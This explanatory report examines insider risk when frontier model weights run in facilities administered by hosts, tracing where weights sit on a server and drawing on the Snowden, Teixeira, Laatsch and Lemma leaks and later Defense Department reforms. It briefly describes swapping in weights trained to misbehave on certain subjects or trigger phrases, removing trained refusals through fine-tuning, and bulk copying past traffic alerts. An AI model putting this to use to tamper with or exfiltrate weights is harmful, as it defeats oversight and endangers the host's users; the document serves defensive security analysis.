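# Insider risk from host administrators when frontier model weights run in customer facilities

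## What can a host's administrators reach when frontier weights run on its machines?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Setting the weights through training is very expensive, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. For years, the companies that trained the strongest models, usually called frontier models, kept the weights on machines they controlled and let customers send in questions over the internet.

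Developers such as OpenAI and Google now also put models on machines that other organisations run, including classified military networks, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory and servers in customers' own data centers. The host, meaning the organisation whose facility and staff run the machines, uses its own employees or contractors to replace disks, manage accounts, install updates and watch for intruders. The developer did not hire these administrators and often cannot see what they do. Insider risk from host administrators is the possibility that one of them uses legitimate access to copy the weights, tamper with them or misuse the model, or helps an outsider do so.

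### Why a copy matters

The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights as the part of an AI company most worth guarding, because they condense everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and, according to RAND, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It said the thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, from the weights.

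Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that a current model from the Chinese company Moonshot has 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 3 terabytes, or half that if the developer rounds each weight to four bits, a common way of saving memory called quantisation. RAND counts size as a help to the defender because a bulky copy is easier to spot and stop. That is a fair point about a remote hacker but a weaker one about somebody in the server room, since a single large hard drive can hold several such files.

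Nobody can recall stolen weights. A developer can stop a customer from abusing a hosted model by closing the account, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's disk. The theft may also go unnoticed, because copying leaves the original in place. Once one holder posts the file publicly, everyone who downloads it can post it again. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spoke of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when discussing models whose weights developers publish on purpose. The same risk applies to weights that a thief publishes.

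Most of the developer's safeguards also stay behind, because they are separate from the weights. These include the filters that scan questions and answers, the identity checks on customers, the usage logs and the staff who read them. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests does travel with the weights, because it is trained into them, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken it with further training. No lab can enforce a guardrail after a download, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

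### Four arrangements, and who administers each

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own cluster and its own employees administer it. The developer is then its own host, so it chooses who gets access, reads the logs and can switch the service off. RAND wrote its recommendations for this case. But developers also rent a lot of capacity from commercial cloud companies, whose staff look after the buildings and hardware.

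The second arrangement is a classified cloud region, a group of data centers that a cloud company runs only for government customers. The US Defense Department grades such services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information and information from national security systems, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The scale in an early Defense Department cloud security guide stops at Level 6.

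Microsoft's version, Azure Government Secret, has three regions more than 500 miles apart and a direct connection to the department's Secret-level network. Cleared US citizens operate it. Amazon's AWS runs equivalents for Secret and Top Secret data. The Level 6 rules require the whole infrastructure to be dedicated to government work and physically separate from non-government systems, but software separation is enough between government customers. An administrator of that software layer may therefore have privileged access to several agencies' systems. These administrators hold clearances, but they work for the cloud company. If that company also trained the model, as Google may have, the same firm is again both developer and host.

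Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Venado is a government machine, but a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration. The people with technical control of the machine may well be the contractor's employees.

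The last arrangement is a server that a company owns and keeps on its premises. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a system that customers host, control and manage themselves, and that needs no connection to Google. Its datasheet, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, offers Google's AI models on that system, which Google built to stay disconnected "in perpetuity". The administrators can be the ordinary IT staff of a bank or manufacturer, who usually have no security clearances. Google also supplies the same product to the military. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced its authorisation at Impact Level 6, adding to earlier Level 5 and Top Secret accreditations.

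Outsiders often find it hard to tell which arrangement applies. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy AI at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement identifies the networks but not the machines or who administers them. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling details at the time. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers embedded with the military. Anthropic's Claude had reached classified networks inside a toolkit from the software contractor Palantir, which puts another firm between the developer and the machine.

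### The path of the weights through an unprotected server

When a model starts up, the server reads the weights from storage into its main memory and sends them over a link to the GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), which keep them in their own memory for as long as the service runs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a sufficiently privileged party can read the weights in main memory and on the links if the server has no special hardware protection. Such parties include the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), another customer on the same machine and anyone with physical access. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and their paper measures how a remedy affects performance, but their description of the unprotected server is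 uncontroversial.

| Where the weights are | What is there | Jobs that give access |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The complete file | Storage administration; custody of the encryption keys |
| Backups | Further complete copies, often on other systems | Backup administration |
| Main memory | Readable weights during loading, sometimes for longer | Virtualisation; operating system administration |
| Link to the GPU | Readable weights in transit | Virtualisation; physical maintenance, with specialised equipment |
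| GPU memory | Readable weights, often split across many GPUs | Virtualisation; operating system administration; indirectly, hardware management |

Storage and backups are easy to underrate as a risk. Disk encryption protects a drive that somebody carries out of the building, but it does little against an administrator of the running system, which has to decrypt the file to load it. Storage also holds the whole model in one file or an organized set of files, while a large model in GPU memory may be spread across several machines. The GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's tests each have 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1,460. A model of 3 trillion weights at four bits each needs 1,500 gigabytes, so anyone taking it from GPU memory would have to collect pieces from more than one server and fit them together.

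Virtualisation staff run the hypervisor, which on an ordinary server lets them inspect the memory and disks of every virtual machine, including one that the developer set up and locked. Hardware management staff work at a lower level, through a small separate controller in each server. They can use it to restart the server, update its built-in software and change what it loads at startup, even when the main operating system is off. Physical maintenance staff handle the parts themselves, and a failed drive returned to its manufacturer exposes its data unless somebody has encrypted or destroyed it.

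The table leaves out two jobs because they aren't tied to a single point on the path. Identity administrators decide which accounts exist and what each may do, so even those without access to the weights may be able to grant it to themselves or someone else. Security monitoring staff look after software that often has deep rights on every server, and they know which actions set off an alarm. An insider on this team is awkward for the host, which depends on the team to find insiders.

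Real systems vary in how sharply they divide these powers. For a portable version of its air-gapped system, Google Cloud's *Predefined role descriptions* lists separate roles for setting security permissions, debugging storage, changing storage secrets and deciding where audit logs go. The security role covers permissions on the underlying infrastructure but gives no access to customers' projects. A second Google Cloud document, also titled *Predefined role descriptions*, has separate roles for backups, whole clusters of machines and private network connections. On paper, no one person needs to hold all these powers. But Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* warns that every organisation defines its roles differently and that several roles may share a task, so one person in a small IT department can easily hold several roles.

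Unlike administrators, ordinary users send questions and get answers without being able to reach the weights file. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and recommended interfaces that resist copying. Administrators' wide access on an unprotected server is thus a by-product of how people build servers rather than a requirement for running the model.

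### Four kinds of harm

Copying the weights is the harm that gets the most attention, and the second is altering them. Anyone who can write to the file can replace it with a version trained to behave differently, perhaps only on certain subjects or when a certain phrase appears. This harms the host's own users, such as an analyst who unknowingly relies on a skewed summary. RAND's study covers only copying, although RAND agrees that protecting a model's integrity is important. Comparing the file with a fingerprint the developer supplies will expose a swap, as long as the person running the comparison isn't the one suspected of making the swap.

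Without copying the weights, an administrator can run unauthorised private work on the host's installation or turn off the filters and logs around the model. In an apparent case of unauthorised use in April 2026, a group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies had probably had access and that a leak was nearly inevitable. Nothing in the account suggests that the group obtained the weights.

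An insider can also do harm by helping an outsider, for instance by creating an account, silencing an alarm or telling a foreign intelligence service which machine to target. Even a small favour like this can spare the attacker the hardest part of a break-in. The insider may never open the file, so a host that watches only for people who access the weights will miss this.

### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

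Under the US government's definition of insider threat, harm can occur "wittingly or unwittingly", and it counts even if the insider thinks the act is righteous or harmless. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo mainly about AI models acting as insiders, collects the official wording and reduces it to two elements, authorised access and an action that damages national security.

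A malicious insider may act for money, out of a grievance or from conviction. The cases that Pistillo and colleagues list include that of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. The case is only an analogy because it involved no AI model, but it shows that an administrator can do serious damage without taking anything.

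A coerced insider acts knowingly but unwillingly, because somebody has threatened a relative or holds a debt or a secret over them. Their record may be clean until the day of the threat, so a background check alone is a poor defence. A careless insider may cause a breach without intending to, for example by leaving a second copy on a test machine, including the model folder in a routine backup to a less secure system, or lending a colleague a password. A similar slip with a document may expose a page or two, but one forgotten copy of the weights contains the complete model.

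### How long stolen weights keep their value

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download one that is just as good. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, therefore gives a rough estimate of how long a stolen model keeps that value. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag on December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach that level, 93 days earlier. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

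The three-month figure is the lag at one point in time. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open model came out. Several other flagship releases were 71 to 175 days behind on the day they came out. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

These figures compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a host may receive a model before the public does. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos while it was not yet publicly available. A copy taken at that stage would have kept its advantage for longer than the lag between public models implies.

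The measured lag between open and frontier models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers train on public questions, on purpose or by accident. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking skills, a particular concern for governments, at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. This evidence supports a range of three months to most of a year better than any single number for how long a newly released frontier model stays ahead of open ones.

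An old model's weights have close to zero value to a thief who only wants a capable model. Los Alamos put o3 on Venado in August 2025, and such a thief would now do better to download Kimi, an open-weight model. In this one respect, a host that updates its models slowly is a less attractive target.

However, some of the weights' value is unrelated to general ability, and the lag does not measure it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that developers have used Defense Department data to train models further. Those models' weights may carry traces of the data, which would be valuable for as long as the data stays sensitive. An adversary with a copy can also study at leisure how to mislead the model an agency relies on, and that knowledge is useful until the agency changes models. Weights that have been tampered with likewise do damage for as long as the host keeps running them.

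### Has a host insider ever taken frontier weights?

No public case exists, as of early December 2026, of a host's administrator or contractor taking the weights of a current frontier model.

The closest precedent is almost three years old. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a link to it appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mensch did not say whether the employee was an administrator. The employee had a real copy of Mistral's weights, but it was a quantised version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's freely available Llama 2 and, in Mensch's words, distributed "quite openly". The model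 still beat every model but GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder. Mistral had put a watermark in the file, which may help a developer trace a leak but did not undo this one. Mensch appears to have left a comment under the post suggesting that the user "might consider attribution", and the files stayed up.

RAND was referring to this leak and that of a Meta language model in March 2023 when it wrote that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, so that leak also began with people the developer had chosen to trust. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) treats the best-known insider case of 2026, an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, as a warning about AI companies' own employees, so the case falls outside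 this section.

The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence of safety, partly because the deployments are so recent. Los Alamos announced its own in August 2025, and the eight-company agreement dates from May 2026. A classified host that discovered a theft would also have strong reasons not to disclose it, and a carefully made copy might never be discovered. The closest documented cases, involving people with comparable jobs and access, are leaks of classified documents by cleared IT staff.

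## What do the Snowden and Teixeira leaks show about cleared IT staff?

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both maintained computers on classified networks, and both leaked documents they did not need to read for that work. Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Official inquiries have described how each man got the documents out and who might have stopped him. Neither case involved an AI model, so both apply to model weights only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

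### How Snowden used an administrator's access

Snowden spent most of his career in IT support. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he held an entry-level technical post at the CIA until 2009, then joined Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought that year. In March 2012 he moved to Hawaii as a Dell systems administrator at an NSA site, where his job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers so that other staff could use them.

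In June 2012, Snowden installed a software patch that crashed servers at several sites, argued with a manager about it by email and was rebuked. He began his mass downloads on July 12, using wget and DownThemAll, two common bulk-download programs that the NSA made available to administrators on its classified networks. Where internal web pages were numbered consecutively, he wrote a short script to collect them all. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

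Snowden then went beyond what his job required. He used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives and copied what interested him. He also got several colleagues to give him their login credentials, which gave him access to material that his own account could not reach. One of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned.

The NSA had some chances to notice what Snowden was doing. A fellow administrator saw that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic did not go off, because moving large amounts of data was normal for someone in his job.

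The network logged what users did on ordinary desktop computers. In August 2012 Snowden requested a hybrid workstation, a physical computer used only to run a virtual one. These machines were common in his office, so he needed no special approval. The committee found that this setup gave him a loophole, but officials blacked out the details before publication.

In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst with access to more documents. His new desk had no hybrid workstation, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours to take files out. He had no work reason to go there, and the committee mentions nobody who challenged him. In May he asked for two weeks of medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3 and reported him to the NSA on June 5, the day the first newspaper story appeared.

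### How much he took, and what his defenders dispute

Snowden is usually said to have removed 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, but that figure is an approximate intelligence assessment. The House Intelligence Committee's review gives both "more than 1.5 million" and "nearly 1.5 million", while its *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) gives "an estimated 1.5 million". The figure excludes 374,000 blank documents that he also downloaded.

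By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than one in a thousand of these documents. The intelligence agencies used forensic analysis to work out which others Snowden would have picked up while collecting the published ones. They knew much less about who held the rest. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset. Snowden says he has not shared the full set with anyone.

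The committee's account of Snowden's character and motives is hostile. The committee traced the leak to workplace grievances and found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with oversight officials. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the conclusions and that his supporters called them biased. Snowden has said that he reported his concerns to more than ten officials. He has also said that his breaking point was congressional testimony in March 2013 by James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence. The downloads began in July 2012, eight months before that testimony, which casts doubt on his account of the timing but does not show what he was thinking when they began.

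The committee's evidence is also second-hand. To avoid disturbing a possible trial, its staff did not interview Snowden, his colleagues or his supervisors. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with those people. This weakens the committee's account of Snowden himself more than its account of his methods, which comes largely from the NSA's forensic work. The methods are more useful to anyone running a classified network, since a whistleblower and a spy could have used the same ones.

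### The NSA's forty reforms, and the 2016 audit

The committee thought that fairly simple measures would have sharply cut the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. It listed automatically detecting malicious use of download tools, disabling removable drives on the computers of staff who didn't need them, and requiring two-person control over any transfer to removable media.

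In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 initiatives, including two-person control, fewer privileged users and fewer data transfer agents (the people allowed to move files on and off the network with removable media). Joyce (2025), in *DCSA Director*, reports that the head of the Defense Department's security agency said Snowden's leak helped bring about the department's center for analysing insider threats, along with Chelsea Manning's earlier leak and a mass shooting by a Navy contractor.

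The NSA's director wanted all 40 initiatives finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34. Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General's office then checked seven that they considered especially important, visiting four sites between January and July 2016. They reported their results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which was originally secret. Government Executive (2017) reported that a redacted version was released after a freedom of information request.

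| Reform | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New model with tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count of administrators, with removal of unneeded rights | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
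| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively done |

The audit's findings on physical security may matter most to a host that holds model weights. At three of the four sites, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the machine rooms. A rule that two people must enter together protects less if one of them can open any rack while the other looks elsewhere. The audit did not separately test two-person control over copying to removable media, one of the measures the committee thought might have stopped Snowden.

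The NSA had the least success in reducing its number of privileged users. Before the leak, it did not know how many it had. Officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. The NSA removed privileges from some users, made them reapply and reported a reduction in July 2013, but the auditors found that the number then rose steadily.

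The NSA handled data transfer agents similarly. Its manual list of agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so in January 2014 it required everyone to reapply. It compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and declared the initiative complete. The number of agents then grew throughout the following year.

The auditors credited the NSA with taking rights away from people who didn't need them, but found no lasting fall in the number of privileged users. However, FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) summarised the audit as showing that the NSA had reduced its number of administrators.

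NSA managers replied that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, that no single measure could remove insider risk and that their layers of defence had reduced it significantly. The auditors accepted that the risk could not be zero but kept their findings. Their report is evidence of how slowly such reforms can go, even at an agency with plenty of money and technical skill, just after the worst leak in its history. It is ten years old, so it is poor evidence of the NSA's current state.

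### Teixeira's access, and the colleagues who noticed

Teixeira enlisted in 2019 and trained as a "cyber transport systems" apprentice, a job maintaining networks. He received a Top Secret clearance in June 2021 and worked in the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he had access to many classified systems to maintain them. One was the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a Top Secret network and one of the two from which Snowden had taken files. The access Teixeira had for maintaining JWICS also let him read the intelligence on it.

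Teixeira began posting classified material to a Discord chat group as early as February 2022. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten, but around January 2023 he switched to photographs of documents. He reportedly feared being caught transcribing at work, so he took the documents home and photographed them there. Defense One's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023) put the number of leaked documents in the hundreds.

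His colleagues observed four incidents:

- In July or August 2022 somebody saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote it down.
- On September 15, 2022 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. Superiors told him to shred the note, though nobody checked what was on it or whether he had destroyed it. They also ordered him to stop researching subjects that he had no need to know.
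- On October 25, 2022 he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information. He received another order to stop.
- On January 30, 2023 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence content once more.

Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents. After the fourth, the squadron gave security officials a heavily toned-down account without the memos, and the officials took no further action. The inspector general concluded that three people in the unit had understood their duty to report what they knew and had intentionally failed to do so. Some had feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general judged that a full report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. But Teixeira had already been posting for about five months by the first incident, so even perfect reporting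 would have come too late to stop the early posts.

Teixeira's unit had also made the need-to-know rule he was breaking less clear. Managers encouraged IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why the networks mattered. The inspector general called this improper because it gave them more classified information than they needed and made it harder to question anyone's need to know. Some personnel thought that a clearance and a login entitled them to read whatever they could find on JWICS.

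On night shifts with no intelligence missions, Teixeira's three-person crew had the facility to itself. The crew mainly watched the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones, and some tasks left a person alone for hours. The facility had no controls to monitor print jobs and no rules about printed material, so anyone on the shift could print large amounts undetected.

Investigators found some negative information during Teixeira's background check. The officials who decide on clearances still granted him one, and they told his wing about the approval but not the concerns. The inspector general thought that Teixeira could have been a candidate for closer monitoring and that his unit might have acted faster if it had known about the concerns.

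The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13, 2023, after the documents had spread from his chat group to the press. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* announced action against 15 other people and the removal of the wing's commander. It also said investigators had found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the leaks, as opposed to his snooping.

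### An insider in the insider threat division, and a help desk contractor

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In March 2025 he emailed a foreign government to offer classified information because he objected to the Trump administration. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identifies the country as Germany. He attached pictures of his government identity cards with his name and photograph covered, but the FBI identified him from other details on one card, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

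An undercover FBI agent then posed as the foreign contact. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025), Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the pages out. Cameras at the agency recorded him tucking folded notes into his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive in a park with nine documents he had typed up, and the FBI arrested him at a second handover on May 29. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and faces up to life in prison when a judge sentences him on January 27, 2027.

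He copied the notes for the undercover agent while the FBI was already watching, so his success in getting them out of the building shows little about whether the agency would have caught him on its own. The public record also doesn't show that he evaded the agency's monitoring because he worked among the people who ran it. His choice of pen and paper is more informative, since handwriting leaves no record of a download or a print job.

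Abraham Lemma's case is less famous but ran for much longer. He worked as a contractor on the help desk of the State Department's intelligence bureau, FedScoop reported. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) says he conspired with Ethiopian officials from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023 and gave them dozens of highly classified documents, notes and photographs. A senior department official said he had exploited his "IT administrator access" to remove them from a secure facility. He pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026 and agreed to a prison term of between 10 years and almost 22. PBS's *U.S. contractor originally from Ethiopia arrested on espionage charges, Justice Department says* reports that the State Department found signs of his activity during a 60-day security review it had ordered because of Teixeira's arrest.

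### The four cases side by side

| | Missing control | Control that existed but failed | What exposed him | Time from first known act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Second person for copying to removable media; detection of misused download tools | Traffic alerts; a colleague's question | Press publication, after his employer missed him | About 11 months |
| Teixeira | Monitoring of printing; night supervision | Need to know; duty to report | Documents circulating online | About 14 months |
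| Laatsch | Not public | None known | A tip about his offer | Under 3 months to arrest |
| Lemma | Not public | Not public | A special security review | About 2 years |

Routine monitoring of the man's computer is not known to have raised the first alarm in any of these cases. But the cases may understate how well monitoring works, because court papers and public inquiries over-represent failures. An administrator whom monitoring catches at the first attempt may quietly lose a clearance and never appear in the news. Joyce says the Defense Department's security agency carries out 2.7 million background investigations a year. Four cases from a population on that scale cannot show how often IT staff betray their employers, though they do show that a betrayal can go on for a year or more.

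Security failed in different ways in the Snowden and Teixeira cases. The NSA lacked technical barriers, and the one colleague known to have questioned Snowden received a plausible answer. Teixeira's unit also had weak barriers, but people there repeatedly saw him break the rules and did not report it outside the squadron. A host could add the missing technical barriers by buying and configuring software. Getting staff to report a colleague is harder, because they may fear the office that receives the report. The Air Force has since tightened its rules on need to know and on reporting.

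Teixeira and Laatsch were technicians, although Joyce's article describes both as analysts, whose work is to read intelligence. According to the Air Force Inspector General, IT specialists need access to systems but "do not require access to intelligence content" to maintain them.

### How far the comparison with weights goes

The inspector general's distinction applies even more strongly to weights. Somebody has to read an intelligence report for it to be useful, but a model can run without anyone reading its weights. In principle, a host could therefore deny readable access to all of its administrators, which an intelligence agency could never do with its whole workforce. Whether hardware can enforce this is a separate question. On an unprotected server, an administrator is in the same position as Teixeira, with a legitimate reason to be on the system and no technical barrier to reading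 its contents.

The ways of getting secrets out differ more. Teixeira's rewritten paragraphs and Laatsch's notes worked because a single page of intelligence can be valuable. Weights are no use in such small amounts. A model with 3 trillion weights stored at four bits each, like the quantised file described earlier, takes one character per weight to write down, so copying it by hand at one character per second would take about 95,000 years. Controls on printers and notebooks, which might have caught Teixeira, therefore do almost nothing to protect weights.

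Snowden's method is the relevant one because he copied files in bulk over an internal network and then moved them to removable media. The Pentagon's auditors say he removed documents over ten months. In that time, a thief could take a 1.5-terabyte weights file by copying about 5 gigabytes a day, a modest amount for an administrator who handles large files. If the NSA had caught Snowden halfway, he would still have had hundreds of thousands of usable documents, but someone with half a weights file has no working model. Further training can sometimes repair a model that has lost a few layers, but a late discovery can still prevent most of the harm if it comes before the copy is complete and in someone else's hands.

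This makes fast detection more valuable for weights than for documents. The size of the file should help, as RAND argued, but Snowden's case shows the risk of relying on it, because traffic alerts are of little use against someone whose job is to move large amounts of data. Administrators who make backups or load a new model onto several servers will also legitimately transfer terabytes. A host can do better by monitoring every read of the weights file. Only a few events, such as a restart or a scheduled backup, should involve reading it, and the host can ask for an explanation of any other read. The NSA had no comparably simple rule for millions of documents that thousands of people used every day.

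Two-person control should also be easier to maintain for model weights than for intelligence documents. Intelligence staff have to move documents between networks constantly, which may partly explain why the NSA ended up with more data transfer agents when it wanted fewer. A host has to bring weights in when it installs or updates a model, but it rarely has a legitimate reason to send them out. It could treat any outgoing copy as an exception that needs approval from the developer and two of its own staff.

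Colleagues are likely to be less help in spotting an administrator who copies weights. The people around Teixeira became suspicious because they saw intelligence on his screen and heard him show off what he had read. An administrator copying weights would have a storage console or command line open, as on any other day. Nobody reads weights out of curiosity, so the administrator wouldn't ask odd questions at a briefing either. A more useful witness would be someone like the fellow administrator who asked Snowden about his overfull drive. He had the technical knowledge to see that something was unusual, but no independent way to check Snowden's answer.

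A theft of model weights might also go unnoticed for longer. The Snowden and Teixeira leaks were discovered because the documents became public. Someone who posted weights online would expose the theft in the same way, as the Mistral customer's employee did in 2024. But a buyer who wanted to use the model in secret would have strong reason not to reveal the theft. In that case, Lemma's two years are a better guide than Snowden's eleven months to how long it could go unnoticed.

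## What has the Defense Department changed for its administrators since 2023?

On April 14, 2023, the day after the FBI arrested Teixeira, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review of how the Defense Department protects classified information. The department, which now also calls itself the War Department, has since tightened its rules on monitoring people who use classified networks. It has published much less about limiting what administrators can do on those networks, and very little evidence of whether its units carried out the orders. The reforms were meant to protect classified documents, so their value for protecting model weights can only be inferred.

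### The 45-day review and the memo of June 30, 2023

Before the review was finished, Austin issued a memo on April 17 giving the department's components (the military services, agencies and commands) until May 2 to check whether they were following existing rules (Department of Defense, 2023). On classified networks, those rules required them to control access, keep the systems auditable and monitor users. Austin also told components to apply "least privilege", the principle that people get only the access their work requires.

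For the review, components completed a 50-question survey about their own security, and a central team analysed the answers and read the department's policies, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will create office to monitor users and insider threats*. A senior official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the review did not go into the specifics of Teixeira's case. Federal News Network reported that the department did not release the review, so outsiders know its results mainly from a fact sheet, a press briefing and Austin's memo of June 30. Self-assessment is a weak method for this problem because it relies on units to report their own failings, and Teixeira's unit had played down his conduct to security officials.

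The June memo contained 14 directives, according to DefenseScoop's *Sec. Austin issues new guidance to streamline Pentagon's protection of classified information*. Four of them come closest to an administrator's work:

- Components had to appoint Top Secret Control Officers, who keep track of Top Secret material.
- Components outside the intelligence agencies had until the end of September 2023 to confirm that each person with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (intelligence that requires special permission on top of a clearance) still needed it.
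- Components had to plan for systems that detect electronic devices in their most secure rooms by the end of September 2024.
- Two senior officials had 90 days to set up a Joint Management Office for Insider Threat and Cyber Capabilities.

The first three changes take no technical power away from an administrator. A control officer's register lists only the copies that people declare, so an administrator who copies a file from the command line can leave that copy undeclared. The requirement to have control officers was also not entirely new. They were already treated as mandatory in the April memo. In July, the senior official said they were optional under the department's public policy but not under other policies.

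Revalidating access removes people who have changed jobs, but a network's current administrators will usually pass because they still need access. Device detection may catch a phone, and the senior official told Defense One that it helps with people who bring one in by accident. A detector that relies on radio signals would miss a switched-off hard drive in somebody's pocket, because the drive emits none.

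In its release, the department also warned against an "overcorrection" that would slow information sharing, Clark (2023) reported in *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*. The senior official said the aim was "validating need-to-know — not necessarily turning off access", according to DefenseScoop.

### What became of the Joint Management Office

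The new office was to oversee user activity monitoring across the department, for example by making sure that security staff were told about unusual behaviour on a network. Its deadline was late September 2023. ClearanceJobs pointed out that the government had already created two bodies after earlier insider incidents: a national task force that followed the WikiLeaks disclosures and the Defense Department's own insider threat centre.

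There is no public sign that the Joint Management Office ever opened, and the mid-2023 announcements appear to be the last mentions of it. *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), Department of Defense Instruction 5205.16, assigns responsibilities for dealing with insider threats but does not mention the office. Under the instruction, the department's intelligence undersecretary and chief information officer coordinate oversight of monitoring, the security agency provides shared analysis, and each component controls its own monitoring tools.

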